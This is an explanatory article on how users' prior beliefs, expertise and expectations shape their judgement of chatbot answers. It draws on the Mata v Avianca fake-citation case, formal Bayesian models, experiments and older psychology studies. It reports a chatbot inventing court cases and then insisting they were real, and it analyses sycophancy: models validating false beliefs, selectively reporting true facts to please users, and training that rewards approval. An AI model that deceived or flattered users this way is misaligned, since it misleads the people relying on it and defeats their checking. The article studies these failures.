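# How users' expectations and knowledge shape their judgement of chatbot answers

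## What it means to judge a chatbot's answer correctly

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Current ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever the user has typed. Their answers are often right but sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer usually looks much like a right one, so users have to decide whether to believe each one. Psychologists, computer scientists and AI safety researchers study how well people make these decisions and what leads them to make mistakes.

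Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador (*Mata v Avianca sanctions order*, 2023). Schwartz, one of his lawyers, used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and it supplied court decisions that did not exist. *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT*, an account by the law firm Hinshaw, includes excerpts in which he asks ChatGPT whether one decision, Varghese, is a real case, then what its source is, then whether the others are fake. ChatGPT replied that none was invented and that he would find them in reputable legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. He took this as confirmation. In June 2023 the judge ordered the lawyers to pay $5,000.

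### Four influences on the verdict

Schwartz already believed Varghese was a genuine decision when he asked the chatbot about it. This was his prior belief, which is what a user thinks the answer is, and how firmly, before seeing the chatbot's answer. The reply was a congruent answer, meaning one that agrees with the user's prior belief. It is reasonable to judge an answer against a prior belief. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia should reject an answer of Sydney, however well written. The problem is confirmation bias, which is seeking or favouring evidence for what one already believes.

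Domain knowledge is what the user knows of the field as a whole, including how to check a claim in it. Schwartz knew how to look up a case, and Proskauer, another law firm, notes that he searched for some of the decisions and could not find them. But he told the court that his firm's database had limited access to federal cases, so he had less reason than a lawyer with full access to conclude that the decisions did not exist. Users' knowledge can also make a method of checking look more effective than it is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. They concluded that the participants probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not. A person can do well by answering the questions they know and deferring to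 the model on the rest, without detecting any flaw in its reasoning.

The curse of knowledge is the difficulty people have, once they know something, in judging how things look to someone who does not know it. An expert who spots a chatbot's error at a glance may therefore overestimate how easily a newcomer would spot it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) credits the term to Robin Hogarth.

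Schwartz also had a badly mistaken expectation of how often, and on which questions, ChatGPT is right. He testified that he had assumed it was "like a super search engine", according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. So when he could not find a case, he supposed that it existed but was unpublished, on appeal, or hard to get at. This looks like automation bias, which means giving too much weight to a machine's output and too little to contrary evidence. The bias lies in how he explained away the failed searches, which should have counted against the answer. A high expectation alone is not automation bias, since some machines deserve it.

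Finally, users may judge an answer by its form, meaning its length, tone, layout and detail. The invented opinions, as Proskauer points out, cited real cases and named real judges, so they looked genuine. Chatbots also write text that is easy to read and understand. Psychologists call this ease fluency, and readers can mistake it for a sign of truth. Length may have a similar effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports that longer explanations from models of that period made people more confident in the answer, even when the extra length did not improve its accuracy.

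Nobody can say how much each influence contributed to Schwartz's mistake, because all four acted in the same direction. Separating their effects requires experiments that change one influence and hold the others constant.

### Sycophancy, and why training can produce it

A second opinion is useful only if the adviser would have disagreed had the person asking been wrong. Chatbots often fail this condition because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's views or wishes at the expense of accuracy. It is unclear whether the replies to Schwartz were sycophantic, since a model that invents a case may tell anyone who asks that the case is real. Finding out would require asking the same question several times, with and without a hint of what the user hopes to hear, and checking whether the answer changes.

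The last clause of the definition, about accuracy, matters a good deal when reading published rates of sycophancy. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a test of three chatbots on mathematical and medical questions, which found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of interactions. That figure includes cases in which the model gave way to a user who was right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that, in the same test, the chatbots changed a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases. Like this definition, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only "inappropriate agreement", meaning validation of something that called for correction, qualification or resistance.

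Sycophancy can arise from training on human approval. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a scoring model, called a reward model, on those choices. They then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often, without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model will tend to give those answers higher scores.

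Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases sycophancy. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high-scoring answers, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among answers that agree with the belief than among answers that correct it.

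Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time before this training, and that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one in 62% of comparisons. In the standard scoring model, that preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.5. If all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers another, then with β = 4 the training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4. The raters' mild preference therefore raises the model's rate of endorsing the false belief from 30% to about 76%. By the same arithmetic, a model that almost never endorsed the false belief would barely change, which is why Shapira and colleagues expect little amplification where a model already gives the correct answer with high confidence.

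It is unclear whether real raters prefer validating answers strongly enough to make chatbots flatter users. OpenAI said that a 2025 update to its model GPT-4o was flattering partly because the company had given too much weight to short-term approval. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for validating answers in three collections of human ratings, and it was often strongest when the user was right.

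Users' approval is a poor measure of whether an answer is correct. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model several sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for another answer, the version told to put accuracy first got 81.9% of test questions right, while the version with no special instructions got 59.6%. But human participants rated the more accurate version less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy.

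### Four outcomes

Measuring how well a user judges answers requires knowing which answers were right and which ones the user accepted or rejected. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 150 (correct) | 10 (underreliance) | 160 |
| Answer is wrong | 30 (overreliance) | 10 (correct) | 40 |
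| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The underreliance rate is the share of right answers that the user rejects, here 10 of 160, or about 6%. The user accepts 150 right answers and rejects 10 wrong ones, so 160 of the 200 judgements are correct, or 80%.

Suppose a chatbot gives 200 answers, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong. A user who accepts every answer unread judges 160 of them correctly, or 80 per cent. A sceptical user who accepts 128 of the right answers and only 8 of the wrong ones also judges 160 correctly, because they accept 128 right answers and reject 32 wrong ones. This user's doubt has not improved their overall accuracy, since they rejected one right answer for every wrong answer they caught.

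| User | Overreliance | Underreliance | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| User in the example | 75% | 6% | 80% |
| Sceptical user | 20% | 20% | 80% |

A user can therefore have high overall accuracy while failing to tell right answers from wrong ones, especially when the chatbot is usually right. Which of these users does best depends on the stakes. Rejecting a good recipe or accepting a mediocre one does little harm, but accepting one invented case can harm a lawyer far more than wasting an hour confirming a real one.

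How often users agree with the machine is no better as a measure. The user in the example agreed 90% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether the agreement was deserved. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) criticize a good part of the literature for measuring agreement this way and for asking people how much they trust a system. Trust is an attitude, and people can hold it towards a system merely because it agrees with them.

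Their review also describes a stricter count, which includes only cases where the user answered first and the machine then contradicted that answer. When user and machine agree from the start, the user's acceptance may reflect that agreement rather than any reliance on the machine. This is a fair point about cause, but the stricter count leaves out users who hold a mistaken belief and hear it confirmed, as Schwartz did. The broader definition is therefore more useful for studying prior beliefs, provided that researchers record what users believed beforehand.

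People can be less likely to accept correct advice when an AI system confirms their mistake. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied question-answering teams that could consult two AI systems. Teams switched to the right answer 82% of the time when both systems gave it, but failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time when one system confirmed their own wrong answer.

Classifying each judgement as accepting or rejecting an answer is also a simplification. A chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs, and a sensible reader might believe most of it but look up one date. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by using questions with a single short answer, which makes judgements easier to count but makes the experiment somewhat less like ordinary use.

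### Calibration and discrimination

People usually have some degree of confidence in an answer rather than fully accepting or rejecting it, and that confidence can go wrong in two ways.

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. In the example, 150 of the 180 answers the user accepted were right, or 83%. Feeling 83% sure of each accepted answer would be well calibrated, while feeling 95% sure would be 12 points too high.

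Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the overall level of confidence. A user who says "80% sure" after every one of 200 answers, 160 of which are right, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point about models, using a constant confidence of 0.6. Someone who feels 60% sure of every right answer and 50% sure of every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, since those figures should be 100% and 0%.

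A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. If acceptance counts as high confidence and rejection as low, the user who accepts everything scores 0.5, the user in the example 0.59 and the sceptical user 0.80. The measure therefore separates three users whom overall accuracy could not. For comparison, models' internal confidence mostly scores between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions in the studies that Yona and colleagues review.

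Telling users that a chatbot is right four times in five can correct their calibration, but it cannot help them tell which answers are wrong. For that they need a way to assess each answer, such as knowledge of the subject, a sense of which questions the chatbot tends to get wrong, or a source they can check. Looking things up is not always enough. In one experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, yet they became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, after researching them online.

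### Kinds of evidence

Formal models are best at showing what follows from stated assumptions. Batista and Griffiths, for instance, proved that a perfectly rational learner who mistakes examples chosen to fit their guess for independent evidence will grow more confident in the guess without getting any closer to the truth. Users can therefore become overconfident in this way without being biased. Experiments are needed to determine whether real users resemble that learner.

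Psychology experiments from before chatbots isolate general habits of mind, such as being swayed by fluent prose, with no machine to affect the results. Controlled experiments with chatbots are best at establishing cause, because the researcher knows the right answers and decides who sees which version. But their participants are often not experts and have little at stake. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants and 7 simulated the AI.

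Data from systems in use, including ratings, surveys and court records, best show what people do when the outcome matters to them. The Mata case shows that a practising lawyer can rely on a chatbot's false answer in a real suit, but not how many other lawyers asked the same kind of question and caught the error.

Trials of design changes, such as displaying the model's uncertainty, can show whether a change helps only if researchers count both kinds of error. Suppose a warning made the user in the example reject half of the right answers and half of the wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. Overreliance would fall from 75% to 37.5%, which researchers could report as a success. But underreliance would rise from 6% to 53%, and the user would judge only 100 of the 200 answers correctly.

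## Formal models of a user weighing an answer

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Users can apply it to a chatbot's answer if they can put numbers on their prior belief and on how often the chatbot is right. Few people do this calculation, but its result is what someone who reasoned perfectly would conclude. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

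### When to keep one's own answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. A user is 70% sure of A, and the chatbot gets 80% of such questions right, whichever answer is correct. In 100 cases like this, A would be right in 70, and the chatbot would answer A in 56 of them. B would be right in 30, and the chatbot would wrongly answer A in 6 of them. A is therefore right in 56 of the 62 cases where the chatbot answers A, so that answer should raise the user's confidence in A from 70% to about 90%.

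When the chatbot answers B, A is right in 14 cases out of 38, so the user's belief in A should fall to 0.37. They should switch to B, but without much confidence.

Now suppose the user starts out 90% sure of A, and the chatbot is right 80% of the time. In 100 such cases, the chatbot wrongly answers B in 18 of the 90 where A is right, and correctly answers B in 8 of the 10 where B is right. After hearing B, the user should still be 18/26, or 69%, sure of A, so rejecting the chatbot's answer is rational. On a two-option question, users should keep their own answer whenever their confidence in it exceeds the chatbot's accuracy.

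A user who rejects an answer that contradicts their belief should still become less sure of that belief. If they were 90% sure before reading the answer and remain 90% sure afterwards, they have ignored evidence, which is confirmation bias even though rejecting the answer was reasonable. An experimenter who records only whether users accept or reject answers would miss this mistake.

The same calculation is shorter with odds. A user who is 70% sure of A puts the odds in favour of A at 7 to 3, or about 2.33. The chatbot is four times as likely to answer A when A is right (80%) as when B is right (20%), so an answer of A multiplies the odds by 4 and an answer of B divides them by 4.

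The factor of 4 applies when the chatbot's mistakes are independent of the user's. They often aren't for popular misconceptions, because the chatbot learned from text by people who hold them. If it gave the popular answer 80% of the time when that answer was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong, its agreement with the user would multiply the odds by only 1.33, and the user's belief would rise only from 0.70 to 0.76.

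### Judging the chatbot by its answers

Users seldom know how reliable a chatbot is on their topic, and its answers give them some evidence of this. Suppose a user thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a good one, right 90% of the time, or a useless one, right 50% of the time. The user is 90% sure that the answer is A. A good chatbot will agree with the user if both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), a total probability of 0.82. A useless one will agree half the time. If the chatbot agrees, the probability that it is good rises from 0.50 to 0.82/(0.82 + 0.50), or 0.62. If it disagrees, the probability falls to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.50), or 0.26.

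It is therefore reasonable to think better of a source that agrees with you, but only if your confidence is justified. Consider a user who feels 90% sure of every answer but is right only half the time. A good chatbot will agree with this user on half the questions, and so will a useless one. Each agreement multiplies the user's odds that the chatbot is good by 1.64, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.36, so one of each cuts the odds by about 40%. The longer this user works with a good chatbot, the more certain they become that it is useless. If a chatbot always echoed them instead, they would be 92% sure it was the good one after five different questions.

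Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call this belief-based trust. They contrast it with outcome-based trust, where people compare a source's past answers with what turned out to be true, as one might compare pregnancy tests with later births. They examined a general model of belief-based trust by the philosopher Erik Olsson. If P is the user's belief in a claim and T is the average reliability they expect of the source, then hearing the source confirm the claim changes the belief to

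TP / (TP + (1 − T)(1 − P)).

At the same time, the user adjusts the weight on each reliability x they consider possible in proportion to xP + (1 − x)(1 − P), the chance that a source of that reliability would have confirmed the claim. When x and P are both 0.9, this chance is the 0.82 above.

The model goes wrong when a user applies it to a series of messages, because it carries belief and trust forward as separate quantities although each has already influenced the other. Suppose the source in the example confirms A in one message and contradicts it in another, making a fresh attempt at the question each time. The two messages should cancel, leaving the user 90% sure. Olsson's formulas leave the user 88% sure if the confirmation came first and 86% sure if it came second. Von Sydow and colleagues describe simulations in which solitary learners who revised their trust this way did about as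 well as learners whose trust never changed, and slightly worse when the source was much better than chance. When simulated learners could also talk to each other, some groups split into stable opposing camps. Each camp trusted the other so little that it took the other's statements as evidence for the opposite view.

### A chatbot that sometimes echoes the user

In a variant of the earlier example, the chatbot knows that the user is 70% sure of A. Half the time it repeats the user's view, and the other half it answers honestly and is right 80% of the time.

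If A is right, the chatbot will answer A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If B is right, it will still answer A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Agreement now multiplies the odds of A by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, instead of 4, so the user's belief in A should rise from 0.70 to only 0.78.

Disagreement should change the user's belief as much as it would coming from a chatbot that always answers honestly, because this chatbot disagrees only when it is answering honestly. It answers B with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if B is right and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if A is right. It disagrees less often than an always-honest chatbot, but the ratio is still 4, so the user's belief in A should still fall to 0.37.

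A user who does not know about the echoing will treat every agreement as honest. In 100 cases, the chatbot agrees 81 times and disagrees 19 times. This user's belief in A is 90% after each agreement and 37% after each disagreement, which averages to 80%, although A is right in only 70 cases. A user who knows the echo rate has a belief of 78% after each agreement instead, so their average is 70%, which matches how often A is right. But 18 of the 81 agreements are still wrong, and the user cannot tell which ones from the echo rate.

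Users can also check answers elsewhere, and it seems sensible to check surprising ones first. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, proved that this habit can give a company a reason to make its chatbot sycophantic, even if the company gains nothing from agreement itself. In their model, the company wants users to believe that the chatbot is as reliable on their topic as on the advertised tasks. The answers are numerical estimates rather than choices between two options, which changes what agreement implies.

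Suppose a user expects a figure of 100 and the chatbot's evidence points to 150. A model with precise information might put 80% of the weight on its evidence and answer 140. A model with poor information should put more weight on the expected figure and answer 120. Here an answer far from the user's expectation, rather than close to it, is the sign of a good source. If users check all answers equally often, or never check, the company does best by making the weaker model exaggerate and answer above 120.

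But checking hurts the weaker model, whose answers tend to be further from the truth. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by having the model give some answers closer to 100 than its own best estimate. Cheng and Reshidi define this as sycophancy. In their formal model, honest reporting is never the company's best policy, however users check. The proof covers companies' incentives, not whether companies act on them. It suggests that users should also check some of the answers they already agree with.

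### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Chatbots also supply facts, examples and arguments from which users draw their own conclusions. Batista and Griffiths modelled a sycophantic chatbot, which chooses examples to fit the user's guess. In their model, the user sees initial evidence that leaves several hypotheses open, picks one with a probability equal to its plausibility, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot then draws an example that would be typical if the guess were true, whereas an honest chatbot would ignore the guess and draw its example from the world. The user doesn't know that the example was chosen to fit the guess, and applies Bayes' rule as if it came from the world.

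Suppose a bag holds either 80% red marbles or 80% blue ones, and the initial evidence makes it 70% likely that the bag is mostly red. Of 100 users, 70 guess mostly red and 30 guess mostly blue. The chatbot pretends to draw a marble from the real bag but draws from an imaginary one that matches the user's guess.

A red marble should raise anyone's belief that the bag is red-heavy from 0.70 to 0.90, and a blue one should lower it to 0.37, as in the first example. Users who guessed red-heavy see a red marble 80% of the time, so their average belief rises to 0.80. Users who guessed blue-heavy see a red marble only 20% of the time, so their average belief falls to 0.48. The average across all 100 users is still 0.70.

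The share of users for whom the chatbot imitates each bag equals the probability that users gave to that bag, so red marbles turn up across the group exactly as often as users expected, 62% of the time. Whatever the numbers, evidence that arrives at the expected rate does not shift the average belief. In the algebra, averaging weights each updated belief by the overall probability of the example, which is also the denominator of Bayes' rule, so the two cancel and leave the prior.

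Each user also grows more certain. After ten marbles, a typical user who guessed red-heavy has seen eight red and two blue. Each of the six extra reds multiplies the odds by 4, so the odds have risen by a factor of 4,096 and the user is more than 99.9% sure. A typical user who guessed blue-heavy is just as sure of the opposite. This happens whichever bag is real. If the real bag is blue-heavy, about 70 of the 100 users are now nearly certain of something false, whereas an honest chatbot would have led almost all of them to the truth.

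The users' one mistake is about where the marbles come from. A user who knew would learn nothing from them and stay at 70%.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants started with the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 also suggests narrower rules such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100. After 2-4-6, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences, following one of five sets of instructions. All percentages in the table are shares of those who gave a final guess.

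| Condition | How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Gave even-number sequences from a fixed random list | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Gave sequences that broke the participant's guess but fitted the rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions on choosing sequences | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Gave sequences that fitted both the guess and the rule | 8.4% |
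| Default | Ran the game without instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% |

Participants found the rule five times as often with random sequences as with the default chatbot. After only two new sequences, their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points with the default chatbot and 9.5 points in the confirming condition. It fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming condition and 56.8 points with random sequences. A large fall was appropriate because most people's first guesses were wrong.

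In the comparison closest to the theory, participants found the rule less often with confirming sequences than with disconfirming ones, as the model predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). One reason may be that a sequence can refute one narrow guess and suggest another. For instance, 2-8-14 refutes "increases by two" but fits "goes up in equal steps". Participants did worse with the default chatbot than with the disconfirming one, but this difference was only just significant, and on a one-sided test (p = 0.043).

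The default and confirming conditions did not differ significantly in discovery or confidence. Batista and Griffiths concluded that the two were equivalent, but for discovery they counted any difference of up to 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is twice the discovery rate in the default condition. The data fit the idea that an ordinary chatbot behaves like one instructed to confirm, but such a wide margin makes the claim of equivalence weaker than it sounds.

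Dropout also differed between conditions, with 16.1% of participants in the random condition giving no final confidence rating, against 1.8% in the confirming condition. This probably doesn't explain the gap in discovery. Even if a sixth of the random group had left before giving a final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, that group's discovery rate would still have been about 25%. The confidence figures are harder to correct, because people whose guesses kept failing may have been the most likely to leave.

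### Conversations that feed on themselves

In a longer conversation, the chatbot's reply changes what the user says next. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this loop in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They were studying what they call delusional spiralling, in which people become dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs after long exchanges with a chatbot.

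The simulated user starts out undecided between a true hypothesis and a false one. In each round, the user voices an opinion that reflects their current belief. The chatbot then obtains some data about the world and chooses what to report. With probability π, it picks a reply that validates the user's opinion; otherwise, it replies impartially. The user then updates their belief by Bayes' rule. If early evidence favours the false hypothesis, the user becomes more likely to voice it, and validation from the chatbot then makes them even more likely to voice it again.

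One possible remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up. In the simulations, a chatbot that could report only true data caused fewer spirals among users who didn't know it was sycophantic. But the rate of spirals still rose with π, and at π = 0.1 it was already significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

A chatbot can mislead a user with true statements through its choice of which ones to report. Suppose it finds two facts in each round, and each has a 60% chance of favouring the true hypothesis and a 40% chance of favouring the false one. If it reports one of them at random, 40% of what the user hears will favour the false hypothesis. If it picks facts to please a user who has just voiced the false hypothesis, it can report one that favours that hypothesis unless both favour the true one, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The user then hears support for the false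 hypothesis 64% of the time, or 92% if the chatbot has five facts to choose from. Each statement is true, but a user who assumes they were picked at random will grow more confident in the false hypothesis.

The other remedy Chandra and colleagues tried was a warning. Their warned user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and how its sycophancy works, but not how often it occurs, so the user has to work out both π and whether the hypothesis is true from the same replies.

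Warned users spiralled much less than unaware ones at every level of sycophancy. If the chatbot validated them most of the time, they soon noticed, discounted its replies and stayed near 50:50, so they learned little but did not become deluded. Moderate sycophancy was harder to detect. When π was between 0.1 and 0.5, spirals were still significantly more common with a chatbot that could invent data than with an impartial one. Making the chatbot truthful did not eliminate this difference. For warned users, the truthful sycophant was more dangerous than the one that could invent data, which Chandra and colleagues attribute to selected facts leaving fewer statistical traces than fabrications.

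A perfect reasoner who correctly understands the chatbot's methods can still be wrong, partly through bad luck. Someone who is rightly 99% sure will be wrong one time in a hundred. A chatbot that is honest most of the time deserves some trust, and a user who gives it that trust will sometimes be misled.

There is, however, a limit to how common such bad luck can be. A user who starts undecided gives the false hypothesis odds of 1 to 1. If the user reasons correctly, and chatbots are on average as sycophantic as the user supposed, the average of those odds across many conversations stays at 1, because informative runs of evidence exactly offset misleading ones. Being 99% sure of the falsehood means giving it odds of 99 to 1, so no more than about one user in 99 can be that sure at any moment, or the average would exceed 1. A complete and accurate warning, combined with flawless reasoning,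 therefore makes false certainty rare but does not eliminate it. Chandra and colleagues point out that a rare error may still affect many people when a chatbot has a billion users.

Real warnings fall well short of this ideal. A notice that chatbots tend to agree with people doesn't explain how chatbots select what to report, which the simulated user fully understood. But the simulated user had no other source of information, while real users can consult a book or a friend.

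### What users think the chatbot is doing

Both models produce their most alarming results when users assume the chatbot's replies are a fair sample of the evidence. The 2-4-6 experiment does not settle whether real users assume this. Participants became more confident when the sequences fitted their guesses, as they would if they believed the sequences were unselected. But they might also have become more confident merely because they saw their guess succeed again, without any view about how the chatbot chose the sequences.

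Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, proposed a model in which users expect sycophancy and correct for it. Two users with opposite leanings consult a chatbot, which shifts its honest estimate towards each of them by some amount. Each user subtracts the shift they expect and averages the result with their own prior estimate. The gap between the two users then changes by

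w × [2 × (actual shift − expected shift) − original gap],

where w is the weight that each gives to the chatbot's corrected estimate.

Suppose the users' estimates are +5 and −5, a gap of 10, and w is 0.5. If the chatbot shifts its estimate by 2 towards each user and the users expect exactly that, the gap shrinks by 5, as it would without sycophancy. If the users expect no shift, the gap shrinks by only 3, and a shift of 6 would make it grow by 1.

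In this model, a user who is warned only that the chatbot is sycophantic to some unknown degree should give less weight to its good information as well. The weight w equals U/(U + N + S), where U is the user's uncertainty about the answer, N is the noise in the chatbot's information and S is the user's uncertainty about the size of the shift, all measured as variances. If U and N are equal, w is one half when the user knows the shift exactly, and one third when the user is as unsure of the shift as of the answer.

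Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment with about 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. Talking to a measurably sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic removed most of that effect but did not drive people apart. Both results are consistent with users allowing for the usual amount of flattery but not noticing the extra.

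They also fit users who make no allowance for flattery. In the example above, even people who expected no shift moved closer together, because the chatbot's shift was small compared with their disagreement. Convergence shows that the chatbot conveyed something useful, but not that people recognised the flattery. Batista and Griffiths ruled out useful information by assumption, since their chatbot drew every example from the user's guess.

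People who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than those who used them less (p = 0.02), which is better evidence that people correct for sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the weekly users had learned from experience what to expect. But these users also found the conversations considerably more useful, so they may have given the chatbot's information more weight, which would produce the same pattern in the formula. Choices alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. A more direct test would ask users, before they see the answer, what they think the chatbot would have told someone who leaned the other way.

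## Psychology experiments from before chatbots

Unlike the users in the formal models, real people do not reason perfectly from their assumptions about a chatbot. Psychologists documented several of people's reasoning habits long before chatbots existed. Most participants in these experiments were students, and none was judging a machine, but they probably judged texts much as chatbot users do.

### Judging an argument by its conclusion

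Suppose that no addictive things are cheap, and that some cigarettes are cheap. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, since both premises would still hold if the only addictive things in the world were expensive cigarettes. Most people say it does follow, because they know the conclusion is true. The premises do imply that some cigarettes, namely the cheap ones, are not addictive, but many people reject that conclusion because they don't believe it.

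Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave problems like these to 120 students in three experiments. They told the students to assume that the information was true and to say yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows how many said yes.

| Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
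|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid but unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid but believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid and unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Psychologists call this belief bias. The students still used logic, accepting more valid conclusions than invalid ones overall, but belief had a larger effect when the argument was invalid. In the first experiment, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 46 percentage points for valid arguments and by 84 for invalid ones.

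Perhaps people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. A chatbot user with this habit would rely too much on answers that match their beliefs. Evans and colleagues also consider less worrying explanations. Some students may have thought a conclusion was acceptable if the premises did not rule it out. When the third experiment stressed logical necessity more, the gap between valid and invalid arguments narrowed to just short of statistical significance, but the belief bias remained. The materials were also unbalanced, because people found the believable conclusions very believable and the unbelievable ones only mildly implausible.

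The students did not divide neatly into logical and illogical people. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, 9 also accepted the other, compared with 8 of the 16 who rejected that one. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) found the bias again in 157 participants, who were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted.

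### Rating evidence by its result

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) tested how people treat evidence on a question they care about. The researchers showed 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it the same kind of material, which was two invented studies each. One study found that the death penalty deters murder and the other found that it does not. The studies also used different methods, with one comparing murder rates over time and the other comparing states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so the quality of the methods could not explain a general preference for one result.

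On a scale from −8 to 8 for how convincing the studies were, students who supported capital punishment rated the study that found a deterrent effect 1.4 and the other study −1.8. Opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1. Psychologists call this tendency to find evidence more convincing when it fits one's views biased assimilation. Supporters also said that reading the two studies had moved them 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents said it had moved them 1.7 points further against it.

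The biased ratings have held up much better than the shift in attitudes. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got the same pattern on both measures. But they argue that the original design could not show that mixed evidence pushes people's views further apart, because everybody read both studies and there was no control group. When they randomly varied how much evidence people read on each side, the views of both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence.

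Asking people how much their views have changed is also unreliable. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people rated essays on two controversial issues, and people's reports of their own attitude change showed polarisation on capital punishment. Yet according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes before and after, including the 1993 study, found polarisation. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, by Kuhn and Lao (1996), concludes that genuine polarisation happens but is infrequent.

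People can therefore call evidence weak and still change their beliefs because of it. An experiment that only asks chatbot users how good an answer is might make them look more stubborn than they are.

Scientific training does not prevent biased ratings. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler tested advanced graduate students in the sciences and then surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over parapsychology. Both groups rated research reports higher when the reports agreed with their beliefs. The effect was larger for broad judgements, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate.

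### When prior belief should count

Koehler also argued that his scientists' ratings might be defensible under Bayes' rule. As the earlier calculations showed, a source that contradicts a well-founded belief is more likely to be poor. For example, a physicist who reads that someone has built a perpetual motion machine is right to suspect the experiment even before finding its mistake.

But the same reasoning can go wrong at the next step. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of A and sees two studies, one supporting A and one contradicting it. Suppose also that, like the chatbot in the earlier example, each study was equally likely to be sound, meaning right 90% of the time, or unsound, meaning right only half the time. The reader may then reasonably judge the supporting study 62% likely to be sound and the contradicting one only 26%.

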